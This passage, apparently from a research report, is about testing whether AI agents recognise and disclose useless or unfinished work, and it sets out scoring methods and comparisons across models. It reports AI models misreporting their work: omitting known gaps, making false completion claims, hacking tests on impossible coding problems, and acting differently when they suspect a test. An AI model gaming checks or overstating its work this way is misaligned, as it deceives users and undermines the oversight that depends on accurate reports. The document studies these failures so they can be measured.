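On one reading, the model knew about the gap and didn't mention it. Greenblatt takes the quick admission to suggest that the model "might know at some level" that it had not finished, although he says it is unclear how available that understanding was. He also found that reports sometimes mentioned a gap in a limitations section without making clear that the model had skipped part of the task. In those cases, the model had evidently identified the gap before anyone asked. A tester should classify such a report by what a normal reader would learn from it.

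On the other reading, the model made this check only when the question prompted it. The instructions and the log are both still in the session, so a model can compare them when asked even if it did not do so while writing the report. A fast answer doesn't rule this out, because a model can draw on the whole session without visibly rereading it. The database case fits this reading well, since the agent found the fault only after looking at the routine again.

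The question may also prompt a false confession, since a model inclined to agree might say no even about finished work. Greenblatt does not report asking the question after tasks the model had completed, so we can't tell from his account how often this happens.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much to infer from it. One researcher at an AI company argued that current models do not strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they do not strategically cover them up. Another reader objected to his comparison with a pathologically dishonest colleague, arguing that a model starts each session afresh, and that a manager who saw 100 new employees each make the same mistake once would not call them all dishonest. Others thought many of the failures had as much to do with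 ability as with honesty. One reader thought Greenblatt had been too cautious, because the behaviour looked like a model doing its best to produce whatever training had rewarded.

The quick admissions are good evidence against a determined cover-up, since a model trying to hide a gap would have little reason to admit it to the first person who asked. They don't show whether the model had noticed the gap before the question. Models probably had noticed in some cases and not in others, and the vague limitations sections and the database case are an example of each.

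#### An experiment to separate the readings

A tester could pause a set of sessions just before the agent writes its report and make two copies of each. In one copy, the agent reports as usual. In the other, the tester tells the agent that the user will see only the report, and has it first compare every instruction with its log and list any gaps in private notes.

If the second set of reports mentions many more of the gaps, the agents had mostly left them out because they had not checked. If the notes list gaps that the reports leave out, the agents are withholding problems they noticed. The tester should also include sessions in which the agent finished everything. If the agent lists gaps in those sessions, or says no when asked whether it completed the instructions, it is raising false alarms.

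To check whether an agent reports useless work, the tester could let it keep private notes in both invitation sessions, which differ only in the delivery date. If the agent objects in its notes only when delivery is in May, it has recognised that the file is useless. If it then reports only that the file is ready for the printer, it has failed to disclose what it noticed.

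## Scoring a test, with a worked example

A full test of whether a model recognises useless work runs every check on the same tasks and gives a separate result for each check.

### The protocol

1. Write pairs of tasks that state the user's purpose and differ in one fact. The obvious output should be useless in one version and useful in the other.
2. Fix the questions and the marking instructions before running any model.
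3. Have the model do both versions in separate sessions, with the instructions and tools it will have in real use. Save each output and the report that comes with it.
4. Have at least two people judge each output without knowing which model produced it.
5. Run the knowledge check in fresh sessions, and set aside the tasks on which the model lacks the decisive fact.
6. Read the report on each useless output and record whether it warns the user.
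7. Copy each session at the point where the model has delivered its report, and ask in the copy whether the output serves the user's purpose. Do this for useful outputs too. Each further wording of the question needs its own copy, since the first answer would influence the second.
8. Give a count for each step, along with the number of cases it is out of.

The tester can also check whether the model acts on what it notices by letting it choose between sending the work off and returning it to the user.

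### The example

This example uses invented numbers. A tester writes 100 pairs of tasks, one of which is the pair about the invitations, and gets these results from one model:

| Step | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the knowledge check | 90 of 100 tasks | 90% |
| Avoids the useless output | 30 of those 90 tasks | 33% |
| Volunteers a warning | 9 of the 60 useless outputs | 15% |
| Says a useless output does not serve the purpose, when asked neutrally | 24 of the 60 useless outputs | 40% |
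| Says the same of a useful output (a false alarm) | 20 of 100 useful outputs | 20% |

In 39 of the 90 tasks, the model either avoids the useless output or warns the user about it. In the other 51, the user gets useless work without a warning.

When asked the neutral question, the model rejects 24 useless outputs. It had already warned about at most nine of these, so it had delivered at least 15 without comment. Asking would therefore help, though the model may not have noticed the problems until it was asked.

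The useful outputs come from the other version of each task. The model produced useless work on only 60 of the tasks, and the remaining 40 may be easier to judge, so the tester should also calculate the false-alarm rate on the useful versions of those 60 alone.

### Why a higher detection rate can mislead

Suppose the tester now asks a leading question in new copies of the same sessions: "What makes this output useless to the user?" The model rejects 48 of the 60 useless outputs, twice as many as before, but it also rejects 60 of the 100 useful ones.

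Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make uncertain judgements, separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to say yes. It measures the first with d-prime:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here a hit is a useless output that the model rejects. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(20%) is −0.84. A model that rejects useful and useless outputs equally often has a d′ of 0.

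| Question | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 20% | −0.25 − (−0.84) | 0.59 |
| Leading | 80% | 60% | 0.84 − 0.25 | 0.59 |

The leading question doubled the detection rate without improving discrimination. It only made the model more likely to reject work, whether useful or not. A d′ of 0.59 is low, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.66 under the usual assumptions.

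The readiness to respond has its own measure, the criterion:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

In the example, *c* falls from 0.55 to −0.55, which means the model goes from being biased against rejecting outputs to being biased towards rejecting them.

Real models differ in this way too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a benchmark that tests whether they know when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64, averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that did not). Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

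#### An instruction to look for problems

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer simulations, shows a similar effect from an instruction. Models chose among four designs for a system that runs language models, with help from a simulator that recommended one of them. The researchers had altered one calculation in the simulator. In each pair of problems, its recommendation was still right for one workload but wrong for the other. This tests whether a model can tell when a flaw matters. That is close to recognising useless work, but the flaw is in the simulator rather than in the model's own output.

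With the standard instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in 34 of 87 attempts where the recommendation was wrong and 76 of 87 where it was right. The researchers then told it to read the simulator's code first and check it against the description of the system. With that instruction, it chose correctly in 59 attempts where the recommendation was wrong and 60 where it was right. If a correct choice when the recommendation was wrong counts as a hit, and an error when it was right counts as a false alarm, d′ was about 0.87 before the change and 0.96 after. This measure fits the test only roughly because the models had four options, but most of the apparent gain in detection came from the model rejecting the recommendation more readily.

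GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse overall with the instruction. It identified the altered calculation in 123 of 174 responses, up from 82, but its correct choices fell from 102 to 99. A tester should therefore score the model's verdict, not whether it mentions the decisive fact. For example, a model that mentions the printer's delivery date but still calls the invitations ready has not recognised that they are useless.

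Reviewing a choice can also make it worse, which a count of corrections alone would not show. When Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Terra to review its first choices, it corrected 17 wrong ones but changed 15 right ones to wrong ones.

#### A preference for one word

Some models tend to give a particular answer whatever the question. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing their question to ask whether using a tool was a mistake. Four of the 16 models they tested this way had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they tended to answer "No". The other 12 remained reluctant after the researchers allowed for this tendency.

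In the worked example, "no" counts as detection, so a preference for answering "no" would raise both hits and false alarms. To check for this, the tester can ask the reversed question, "Will this output fail to serve the user's purpose?", in another set of copies and see whether the verdicts agree.

#### Limits of d-prime

With this many outputs, the 95% interval for each d′ runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. Two equal estimates are therefore weak evidence that the two questions work equally well.

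The formula also fails if a rate is 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so a model with no false alarms on 100 useful outputs would get a rate of 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people's guesses about which teammates are AI.

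A more serious problem is that d′ assumes the model's evidence varies as much for useful outputs as for useless ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the equivalent assumption on three small models answering factual questions, and it failed in all 42 conditions. A version of d′ that allows for unequal variation is:

*d*ₐ = √[2/(1 + *s*²)] × [*s* × *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)]

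Here *s* is the spread of the evidence for useful outputs divided by the spread for useless ones. If *s* were 0.6, about the ratio Cacioli estimated for two of the models on a different task, the neutral question would score 0.84 and the leading one 0.31. If *s* were 1/0.6, so that useful outputs had the wider spread, the scores would swap. A single yes-or-no question can't show which case applies. Asking for a probability under both wordings and comparing the AUROCs is safer, because that doesn't require an assumption about *s*.

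### How many useless outputs a test needs

The model rejected 24 of 60 useless outputs, or 40%, but another 60 might have given a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion:

limits = [*p* + *k*²/2*n* ± *k* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *k*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *k*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.40, *n* = 60 and *k* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are 0.286 and 0.526, so the model's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 53%.

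Comparing two models takes more data. Suppose one recognises 40% of its useless outputs and another recognises 55%. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, the tester needs this many useless outputs from each model:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45] / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170

The model in the example produced 60 usable outputs from 100 tasks, so getting 170 would take about 280 tasks. A model that produced only 30 per 100 tasks would need almost 570. A test therefore needs more tasks as models improve.

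Running the same tasks several times is an easy way to get more outputs, but these outputs are not independent. The 87 attempts in each group of Hwang and colleagues' study, for example, came from three runs of 29 problems. An interval calculated as if they were 87 separate problems would be too narrow. Li and colleagues avoided this error in their tests of paired items by resampling whole scenarios, which kept repeated answers to the same scenario together.

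### The selection problem

Each model is tested on its own useless outputs, and a stronger model produces fewer of them. Those it does produce may also be harder to spot, which would make the stronger model look worse at recognising them.

Suppose the 60 useless outputs in the example include 40 with an obvious problem and 20 with a subtle one. The model recognises half of the obvious cases and a fifth of the subtle ones, which gives 20 + 4 = 24, or 40%. A second model recognises each kind at the same rate but avoids more of the obvious mistakes, so it produces only 10 obvious cases and 20 subtle ones. It recognises 5 + 4 = 9 of 30, or 30%. It scores 10 percentage points lower even though its users receive half as many useless outputs.

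*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes that something like this happens in school mathematics. (This Li is not part of the team that studied paired items.) Each model attempted 500 problems and was then asked to check its work. DeepSeek-Chat made 30 errors and corrected 17% of them, Claude 3 Haiku made 148 and corrected 29%, and GPT-3.5 made 168 and corrected 27%. Li suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors, in understanding the problem rather than in arithmetic.

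The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek's rate is based on only 30 errors, so its interval runs from 6% to 35% and includes the other two rates. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's reported shares (44%, 33% and 22%) do not match whole numbers out of 30, so they may be based on fewer errors. The study also does not report how often each model rejected its correct answers. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong answers wrong and Claude only 10%, but without those false-alarm rates we cannot tell how much of the gap reflects an ability to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

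*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because the same judges marked answers from models of different strength. Fifteen models marked one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges caught a smaller share of the errors when a stronger model had written the answers. These errors were wrong answers from models that are now old, so the result may not carry over to useless work. It does show that the detection rate can fall without the judge getting worse.

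There are three main ways to deal with the selection problem:

| Remedy | What it offers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Report every step | Shows that a model with a low detection rate also produces less useless work | A single ranking, and any correction for how hard the outputs are to judge |
| Compare models only on tasks where all of them produced useless work | Removes most differences between the tasks | Most of the data, and the tasks that only some models got wrong |
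| Add a fixed set of outputs by other models or people | Gives every model the same outputs, in any number the tester can afford | Evidence about how a model judges its own work |

The two models in the example can have useless outputs on at most 30 of the same tasks, and adding more models can only reduce that number. Even on the same task, the useless outputs may differ. For example, one model's invitation file might state the delivery date on its first page and another's might not.

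A fixed set provides enough cases, but a model may judge other people's work differently from its own. In Tsui's tests, errors from an outside source triggered far more correction markers (words such as "wait" or "but") than errors in the model's own answer. The difference was 179.5% on one set of mathematics problems and 73.6% on another. A model could therefore do well on the fixed set and still miss the same problems in its own work.

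It is probably best to compare models on the fixed set and use each model's own outputs to decide how far to rely on its self-assessments. The tester should publish the counts for every step in any case, since collecting them takes no extra work.

### AI judges that know the hidden fact

With hundreds of sessions to mark, a tester will probably want a second model to read the answers and reports. Telling this judge what each pair of tasks is about can distort its marking. In Li and colleagues' study of paired items, it led the GPT-5.4 judge to mark nearly all correct answers wrong in the versions without the hidden fact.

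It also marked all 24 incorrect answers to those versions as wrong, so it rejected 119 of 120 answers, correct or not. It made no mistakes on the other 360 answers, where the fact held, so a tester who checked the judge only on those would have thought it was perfect.

In the worked example, a judge told that the invitations were supposed to arrive late would count rejection as the correct verdict in both versions. If it behaved like Li and colleagues' judge, it would mark nearly all 100 verdicts on useful outputs as wrong, including the 80 correct ones. The false-alarm rate would appear to be about 99% instead of 20%.

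The judge should see only the task, the right answer for that version and the model's response. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes as a judge with just these. Telling a judge that the fact no longer applies may not be enough. Li and colleagues told a different judge this in their 500-prompt test, and two human graders still agreed with it less often on the versions where the fact no longer applied (75% and 87%) than on the rest (89% to 97%).

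A second AI judge is a poor safeguard because both judges may make the same mistake. It is better to have people mark a sample from each version. For the neutral question, the tester can avoid the problem by having the model end its answer with a fixed word that a few lines of code can read.

### Design errors and their signs

| Design error | Sign |
|---|---|
| The question is leading | Hits and false alarms rise together, and d′ hardly changes |
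| The test has no useful outputs | A model that rejects everything scores 100% |
| The model prefers one answer word | Its verdicts change when the tester reverses the question |
| The model lacks the decisive fact | It fails the knowledge check on the same tasks where it misses the problem |
| The judge knows the hidden fact | It marks nearly all correct answers wrong in the version without that fact |
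| There are too few useless outputs | The interval for one model includes the other model's rate |
| Repeated runs count as new tasks | The interval keeps shrinking although the number of tasks stays the same |
| The models' own outputs differ in difficulty | A model trails on its own outputs but not on the fixed set |

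## Whether more capable models do better

More capable models tend to leave less of a task undone and to miss fewer hidden facts. But when their work does have a gap, they are not consistently more likely to admit it. The evidence varies between the five steps, and most of it comes from tests of something other than useless work:

| Step | Do more capable models do better? |
|---|---|
| Knows the decisive fact | Untested |
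| Applies it while working | Usually, among one developer's models, but most gains are small and GPT-5.4 is a partial exception |
| Notices the defect afterwards | Unclear, because the comparison on coding tasks is too small to rank the models |
| Tells the user | No consistent gain on unfinished work, and untested on useless work |
| Acts on what it noticed | Some gain on impossible coding problems, and untested on finished work that turns out to be useless |

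### Ranking models by capability

None of the studies covered here varies capability alone. Models from different companies also differ in their training, so it is fairer to compare models from one developer. Even those usually differ in age, training and the software that runs them.

Anthropic roughly ranks its Claude 5 models in its system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 places that model below the Opus and Mythos classes. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes that model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has three versions, luna, terra and sol, and sol is the strongest.

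### Applying a known fact

No study here compares stronger and weaker models on a knowledge check. Wu and colleagues checked four models, but all scored above 90% on an easy question, so the check could show little difference between them.

There is more evidence on whether models apply what they know. KWBench measures how often a model avoids the ruinous mistakes in a professional task, and CORE-100 measures selectivity, or how far a choice changes when the tester removes the hidden fact. The table pairs models from the same developer, with the newer or more capable one first:

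| Developer | Model | KWBench tasks passed | CORE-100 selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.9% | 0.82 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | – | 0.88 |
| | R1 | – | 0.84 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.7% | 0.83 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 13.5% | – |
| MiniMax | M2.7 | 13.9% | – |
| | M2.5 | 11.8% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 0.61 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 10.8% | 0.64 |

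The first model is ahead in five of the six comparisons, but only one of the gaps is large. GPT-5.4 passed 47 KWBench tasks and GPT-OSS-120B passed 24. The Google and MiniMax pairs each differ by five tasks, which is within the variation Maloo found between runs of the same model. The two Claude models differ by 0.10 in selectivity, and their 95% intervals overlap.

GPT-5.4 is the exception on CORE-100, with a selectivity of 0.61. That is no better than two smaller open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B (0.65), and well below DeepSeek R1, which dates from early 2025. Across all ten models, selectivity ran from 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only model more selective than Li and colleagues' human raters (0.87).

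GPT-5.4's low score comes mainly from acting on constraints that do not exist. It did this 31% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-OSS-120B, though it missed real constraints less often (8% compared with 13%). KWBench cannot detect action on absent constraints because it has no matching tasks where the obvious approach is right. This may partly explain why, of the five models tested on both benchmarks, GPT-5.4 came second on KWBench and last on CORE-100.

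#### Stronger models miss things that weaker ones catch

On KWBench, Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 26 of the 47 tasks that GPT-5.4 passed, twice the 13 or so that would overlap by chance. If recognition rose steadily with capability, the best model would pass nearly every task that a weaker one passes. According to Maloo, Opus was better at spotting hidden motives in raw data, such as an adviser who profits from their own advice, while GPT-5.4 was better at office politics and at pushing back on a senior colleague.

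Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Comparing two runs of one model would show how much is noise. Still, the eight lowest-ranked models solved three tasks that none of the top eight did: a hostage negotiation, a pharmacy triage and a company's reputation problem on an employer-review site. Someone who switches to a stronger model can't assume it will catch everything the old one caught.

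#### Size and the car wash

The closest thing to a clean comparison by size comes from Li and colleagues' car wash question. Four of the seven open-weight models they tested belong to the Qwen3 family and range from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and all four favoured walking as the answer.

Among the six models that preferred walking, the average strength of that preference ranged from about 9:1 to about 1,000,000:1 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

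The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred to drive, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B preferred to walk. The larger model's success on the car wash question was a poor guide to how well it handled hidden facts in general, since it had the lowest accuracy of the 14 models in the 500-prompt test of hidden facts, at 70.6%.

### More reasoning effort

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers let users choose how much of it the model does. GPT-5.4 did worse on KWBench with more reasoning, passing 21.1% of tasks at its ordinary setting and 12.8% at its highest.

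The gap is larger than the typical difference between runs of the same model, which was one to three percentage points. Five more tasks produced errors at the highest setting and did not count, but GPT-5.4 would have reached only 14.8% even if it had passed all five. The work that passed also scored lower on average (75.8% against 84.1%).

Maloo does not establish a cause. He observes that models often make up for a missing insight with length, producing 3,000-word versions of the wrong analysis. Extra reasoning may encourage this. It might also help a model carry out the request as written, which on KWBench is usually the trap. Both explanations need testing, and a comparison on one model and one benchmark shouldn't decide the matter.

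Some reasoning does seem better than none, judging by the two versions of Grok 4.1 on the car wash question and by Tsui's tests of self-correction. So a tester should report the reasoning setting along with the model's name, and not assume the highest setting gives the best result.

### Noticing a defect afterwards

The studies of self-assessment give no clear ranking of models. Kaddour and colleagues compared three models, each from a different developer, and the models' AUROCs for finished work differed by much less than their uncertainty.

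Anthropic's newest models provide some indirect evidence. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) reported that testers found them clearer communicators than earlier Fable and Mythos models. Before the release, teams of people used Mythos 5.2 in 16-hour research exercises, and graders assessed the teams' reports. The blogger thezvi quotes the results from Anthropic's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

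The graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2, "like previous models", showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

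Misjudging novelty can make research useless, as it did for the Erdős solutions that turned out to be in the literature already. But people wrote the reports with the model's help, so the exercises don't isolate the model's judgement of its own work. They suggest that a model can save its users much more time and still have an old weakness in judgement.

### Telling the user

The best comparison within families comes from OverclaimBench, which concerns unfinished work, not useless work. Misleading reports are again the false claims and omissions taken together. The table gives the results of Smyth and colleagues for 100 runs of each model, from the weakest to the strongest in each family:

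| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report | Misleading reports per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% (62 of 75) | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% (36 of 61) | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% (40 of 53) | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 22% | 96% (75 of 78) | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 terra | 18% | 90% (74 of 82) | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 41% | 95% (56 of 59) | 56 |

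The strongest model in each family was the most likely to cover every file, so its users received fewer misleading reports than users of the weakest model. But when a model did leave a gap, its strength did not reliably predict whether its report would disclose it. In these cases, the GPT-5.6 models' reports were nearly always misleading, and Opus 5 disclosed gaps more often than the stronger Fable 5.

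Opus 5's lead may have more to do with software than with honesty. In Claude Code, the program that ran the Claude models, Opus 5 appears not to use subagents unless the user asks for them. Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of its 100 runs and Fable 5 in 44. The more often a Claude model used subagents, the more often its incomplete reviews were misleading.

Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result agrees with the separate experiment by Smyth and colleagues, in which requiring subagents had the same effect on Claude models. When the researchers controlled subagent use in this way, they found no effect of capability on misleading reports in either family.

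Another comparison is between two open-weight models from one developer, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash (presumably the lighter model). Both ran in the same program, and each used subagents in 74 runs. Each covered every file in 40 runs, and 65% of GLM-5.3's incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 67% of GLM-5.3-Flash's.

These percentages also have the selection problem, because different models' incomplete runs come from different tasks, and agents admitted gaps more often in the proof review than in other tasks. It would be fairer to compare models on the same task, with gaps of similar size.

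OverclaimBench can't show progress between generations because all the Claude and GPT models in it are from 2026. OpenAI had earlier blamed the false claims of its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI reported reducing such claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. They might have done worse without that training, but OverclaimBench can't show this because it didn't test o3.

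### Acting on what it noticed

Impossible coding problems come close to testing the last step. If a problem has no honest solution, a model can either stop and say so or "hack" the task by writing code that passes the tests, and so technically succeeds, but is useless because it doesn't solve the problem.

*Section 4a*, a web summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, compares it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6:

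| Test | Opus 4.6 hacked | Mythos Preview hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Tasks on a computer's graphical interface, with that instruction | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on each test, and the instruction not to hack helped it more on the coding problems. It still hacked one in five of the impossible coding problems despite that instruction. The tests also do not show whether a model that hacked a problem had recognised that it was impossible.

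Wu and colleagues separated the two, and their results look worse for strong models. Of the four models they warned that requests might be impossible, Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on KWBench, went along with the most requests. But each model faced its own set of requests, and Opus 4.6's may have been harder to refuse.

### What developers measure across generations

Developers could track disclosure better than outside researchers because they can run old and new models on the same tests before release, and they have begun to measure it. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. They also quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

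Anthropic's results mostly point to improvement. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's summary of that model's May 2026 card, describes honesty as clearly better than in Opus 4.7, especially in agent work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model to date on its automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 is also more capable, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as matching or exceeding Fable 5.1 on many evaluations.

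On OpenAI's side, thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, judged that model's alignment to be similar to its predecessors', although it was more capable.

An audit score covers many kinds of behaviour, so a model can score better without disclosing more defects. Developers also have a commercial interest in reporting progress, and they work to improve the scores they publish.

Another difficulty is that newer models more often respond to being tested. Anthropic has investigators examine a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. It argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour,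 or in which direction. If a model is more honest when it suspects a test, some of the improvement in audit scores will not carry over to ordinary use.

### Appearance and substance

Whether the work is becoming more useful matters more to users than progress on the individual steps. Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in April 2026 that the appearance of AI outputs was improving faster than their substance, especially where the work is hard to check.

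In one of his examples, the work was technically successful but clearly not useful. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one job to work on another. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

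METR's comparison of maintainers' decisions with automatic tests somewhat supports the general claim. Across five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the share of changes that maintainers would accept rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR calls this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

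The difference also depends on which models and projects one includes. Among models that were the best available at release, it was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a gap in either direction. The estimate was 21.4 points for Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, but −12.1 for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where acceptance seemed to rise faster than the pass rate.

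The maintainers' reasons for rejecting work show more mixed progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. That fits Greenblatt's claim. But from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, a substantive gain that the tests could not detect.

In a more recent example of such a gain, Anthropic asked its models to cut the loading time of every page in a web app. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, whereas Opus 5 achieved smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved, which could make a faster page worse for its users. Anthropic chose the example for a product launch, so it shows what the newer model can do but not how often such gains occur.

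KWBench found that failed outputs from the best models met more of the criteria for thoroughness than failed outputs from mid-ranked ones. A stronger model's mistakes may therefore be harder to spot, even if it makes fewer of them.

#### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt gave a probability of about 70% that within a year the behaviour he criticised would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about 45% that it would be virtually gone. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

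The forecast is compatible with his claim about appearance because it concerns problems that users can notice and developers can measure. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about the result. Useless work that passes every check may belong partly in this group, since the user often cannot quickly discover the problem.

In his own comparison, Opus 4.6 left large tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, but he attributed most of the improvement to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. He also saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, though this may be because he had begun to give it harder tasks.

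He was also sceptical about Mythos Preview, guessing from its card that it behaved somewhat better than earlier models but was not a huge improvement. He described its 20% rate of hacking impossible tasks as similar to prior models' rates, which does not fit the 37.5% reported for Opus 4.6 under the same instruction.

Greenblatt's forecast runs until April 2027. The improvements Anthropic has reported since he made it are evidence for it, but the OverclaimBench results show that misleading reports were still common among models released after the forecast. Neither settles the question, because the forecast is about tasks as difficult for a future model as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A future model could read every file in OverclaimBench, so that it had no gaps in its reading to hide, and still oversell its work on a harder task.

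## Using self-assessments in agent workflows

Many agent workflows rely on the agent's own judgement to decide when the work is finished, when a person should look at it and what to pass to the next agent. If an agent lays out the late invitations and reports that it is done, the workflow can end the session, skip the human check and send the file to the printer.

### When to stop

Agents sometimes keep going after the work is already good enough. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs in which eight open models tried to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its tests first passed. In one of the two programs that ran the model, this extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of them the agent then submitted the patch it already had.

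The researchers tried prompting the agent to stop and asking it whether it should, but reported negative results for both. A mechanical rule that stopped the agent once the tests had passed twice on the same patch worked better. In a replication, it cut costs by 23%, but the share of issues fixed fell by one percentage point, and the study could not rule out a loss of more than two points. The rule can't detect useless work, because a useless patch can also pass its tests twice.

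An agent should also stop when further work has become pointless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that had stopped returning relevant results. The agents called those results useless 97–100% of the time, yet most rarely stopped searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions when left alone, but got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer after five useless results in a row.

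The agents followed a stopping rule in the prompt only partly, if at all. The rule worked when it was enforced by the harness, the program that runs the model. After five useless results, the harness let the agent do nothing except answer, which made every model succeed more often when a source was failing.

Those agents were judging a tool's results rather than their own work. *DMAIC-Bench*, by Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), comes closer to testing for useless work. Its agents analyse industrial data, and an early check determines whether the later analysis is worth doing. If a gauge gives inconsistent readings, for example, conclusions from them are worthless however well the agent does the calculations. Some tasks come in pairs, with the same check passing in one version and failing in the other.

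On these pairs, 13 models made the right decision 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% when it failed. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly reported the result of the check, then ran an analysis that the result ruled out.

The 19% figure may overstate the harm to users, because the benchmark counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent withholds the result from its report. Experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of such cases (interval 31% to 61%).

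Telling the agents they were allowed to stop helped some of them. The top-ranked agent's rate of correctly stopping rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correctly continuing fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of correctly stopping rose from 17% to 44% without any such loss. Twelve of the 13 models still responded correctly to fewer than half of the failed checks, so it is safer to have the harness block the next step when a known check fails.

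### When to ask a person

A typical rule, from the design guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that an agent should escalate to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a budget. Because printing is irreversible, the agent would have to escalate before sending the invitations to print, even if it were 95% confident in them.

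The first condition depends on the quality of the estimates. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey warn in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that an agent's confidence can look acceptable on standard measures and still be badly scaled for deciding when to hand over to a person.

#### A routing example

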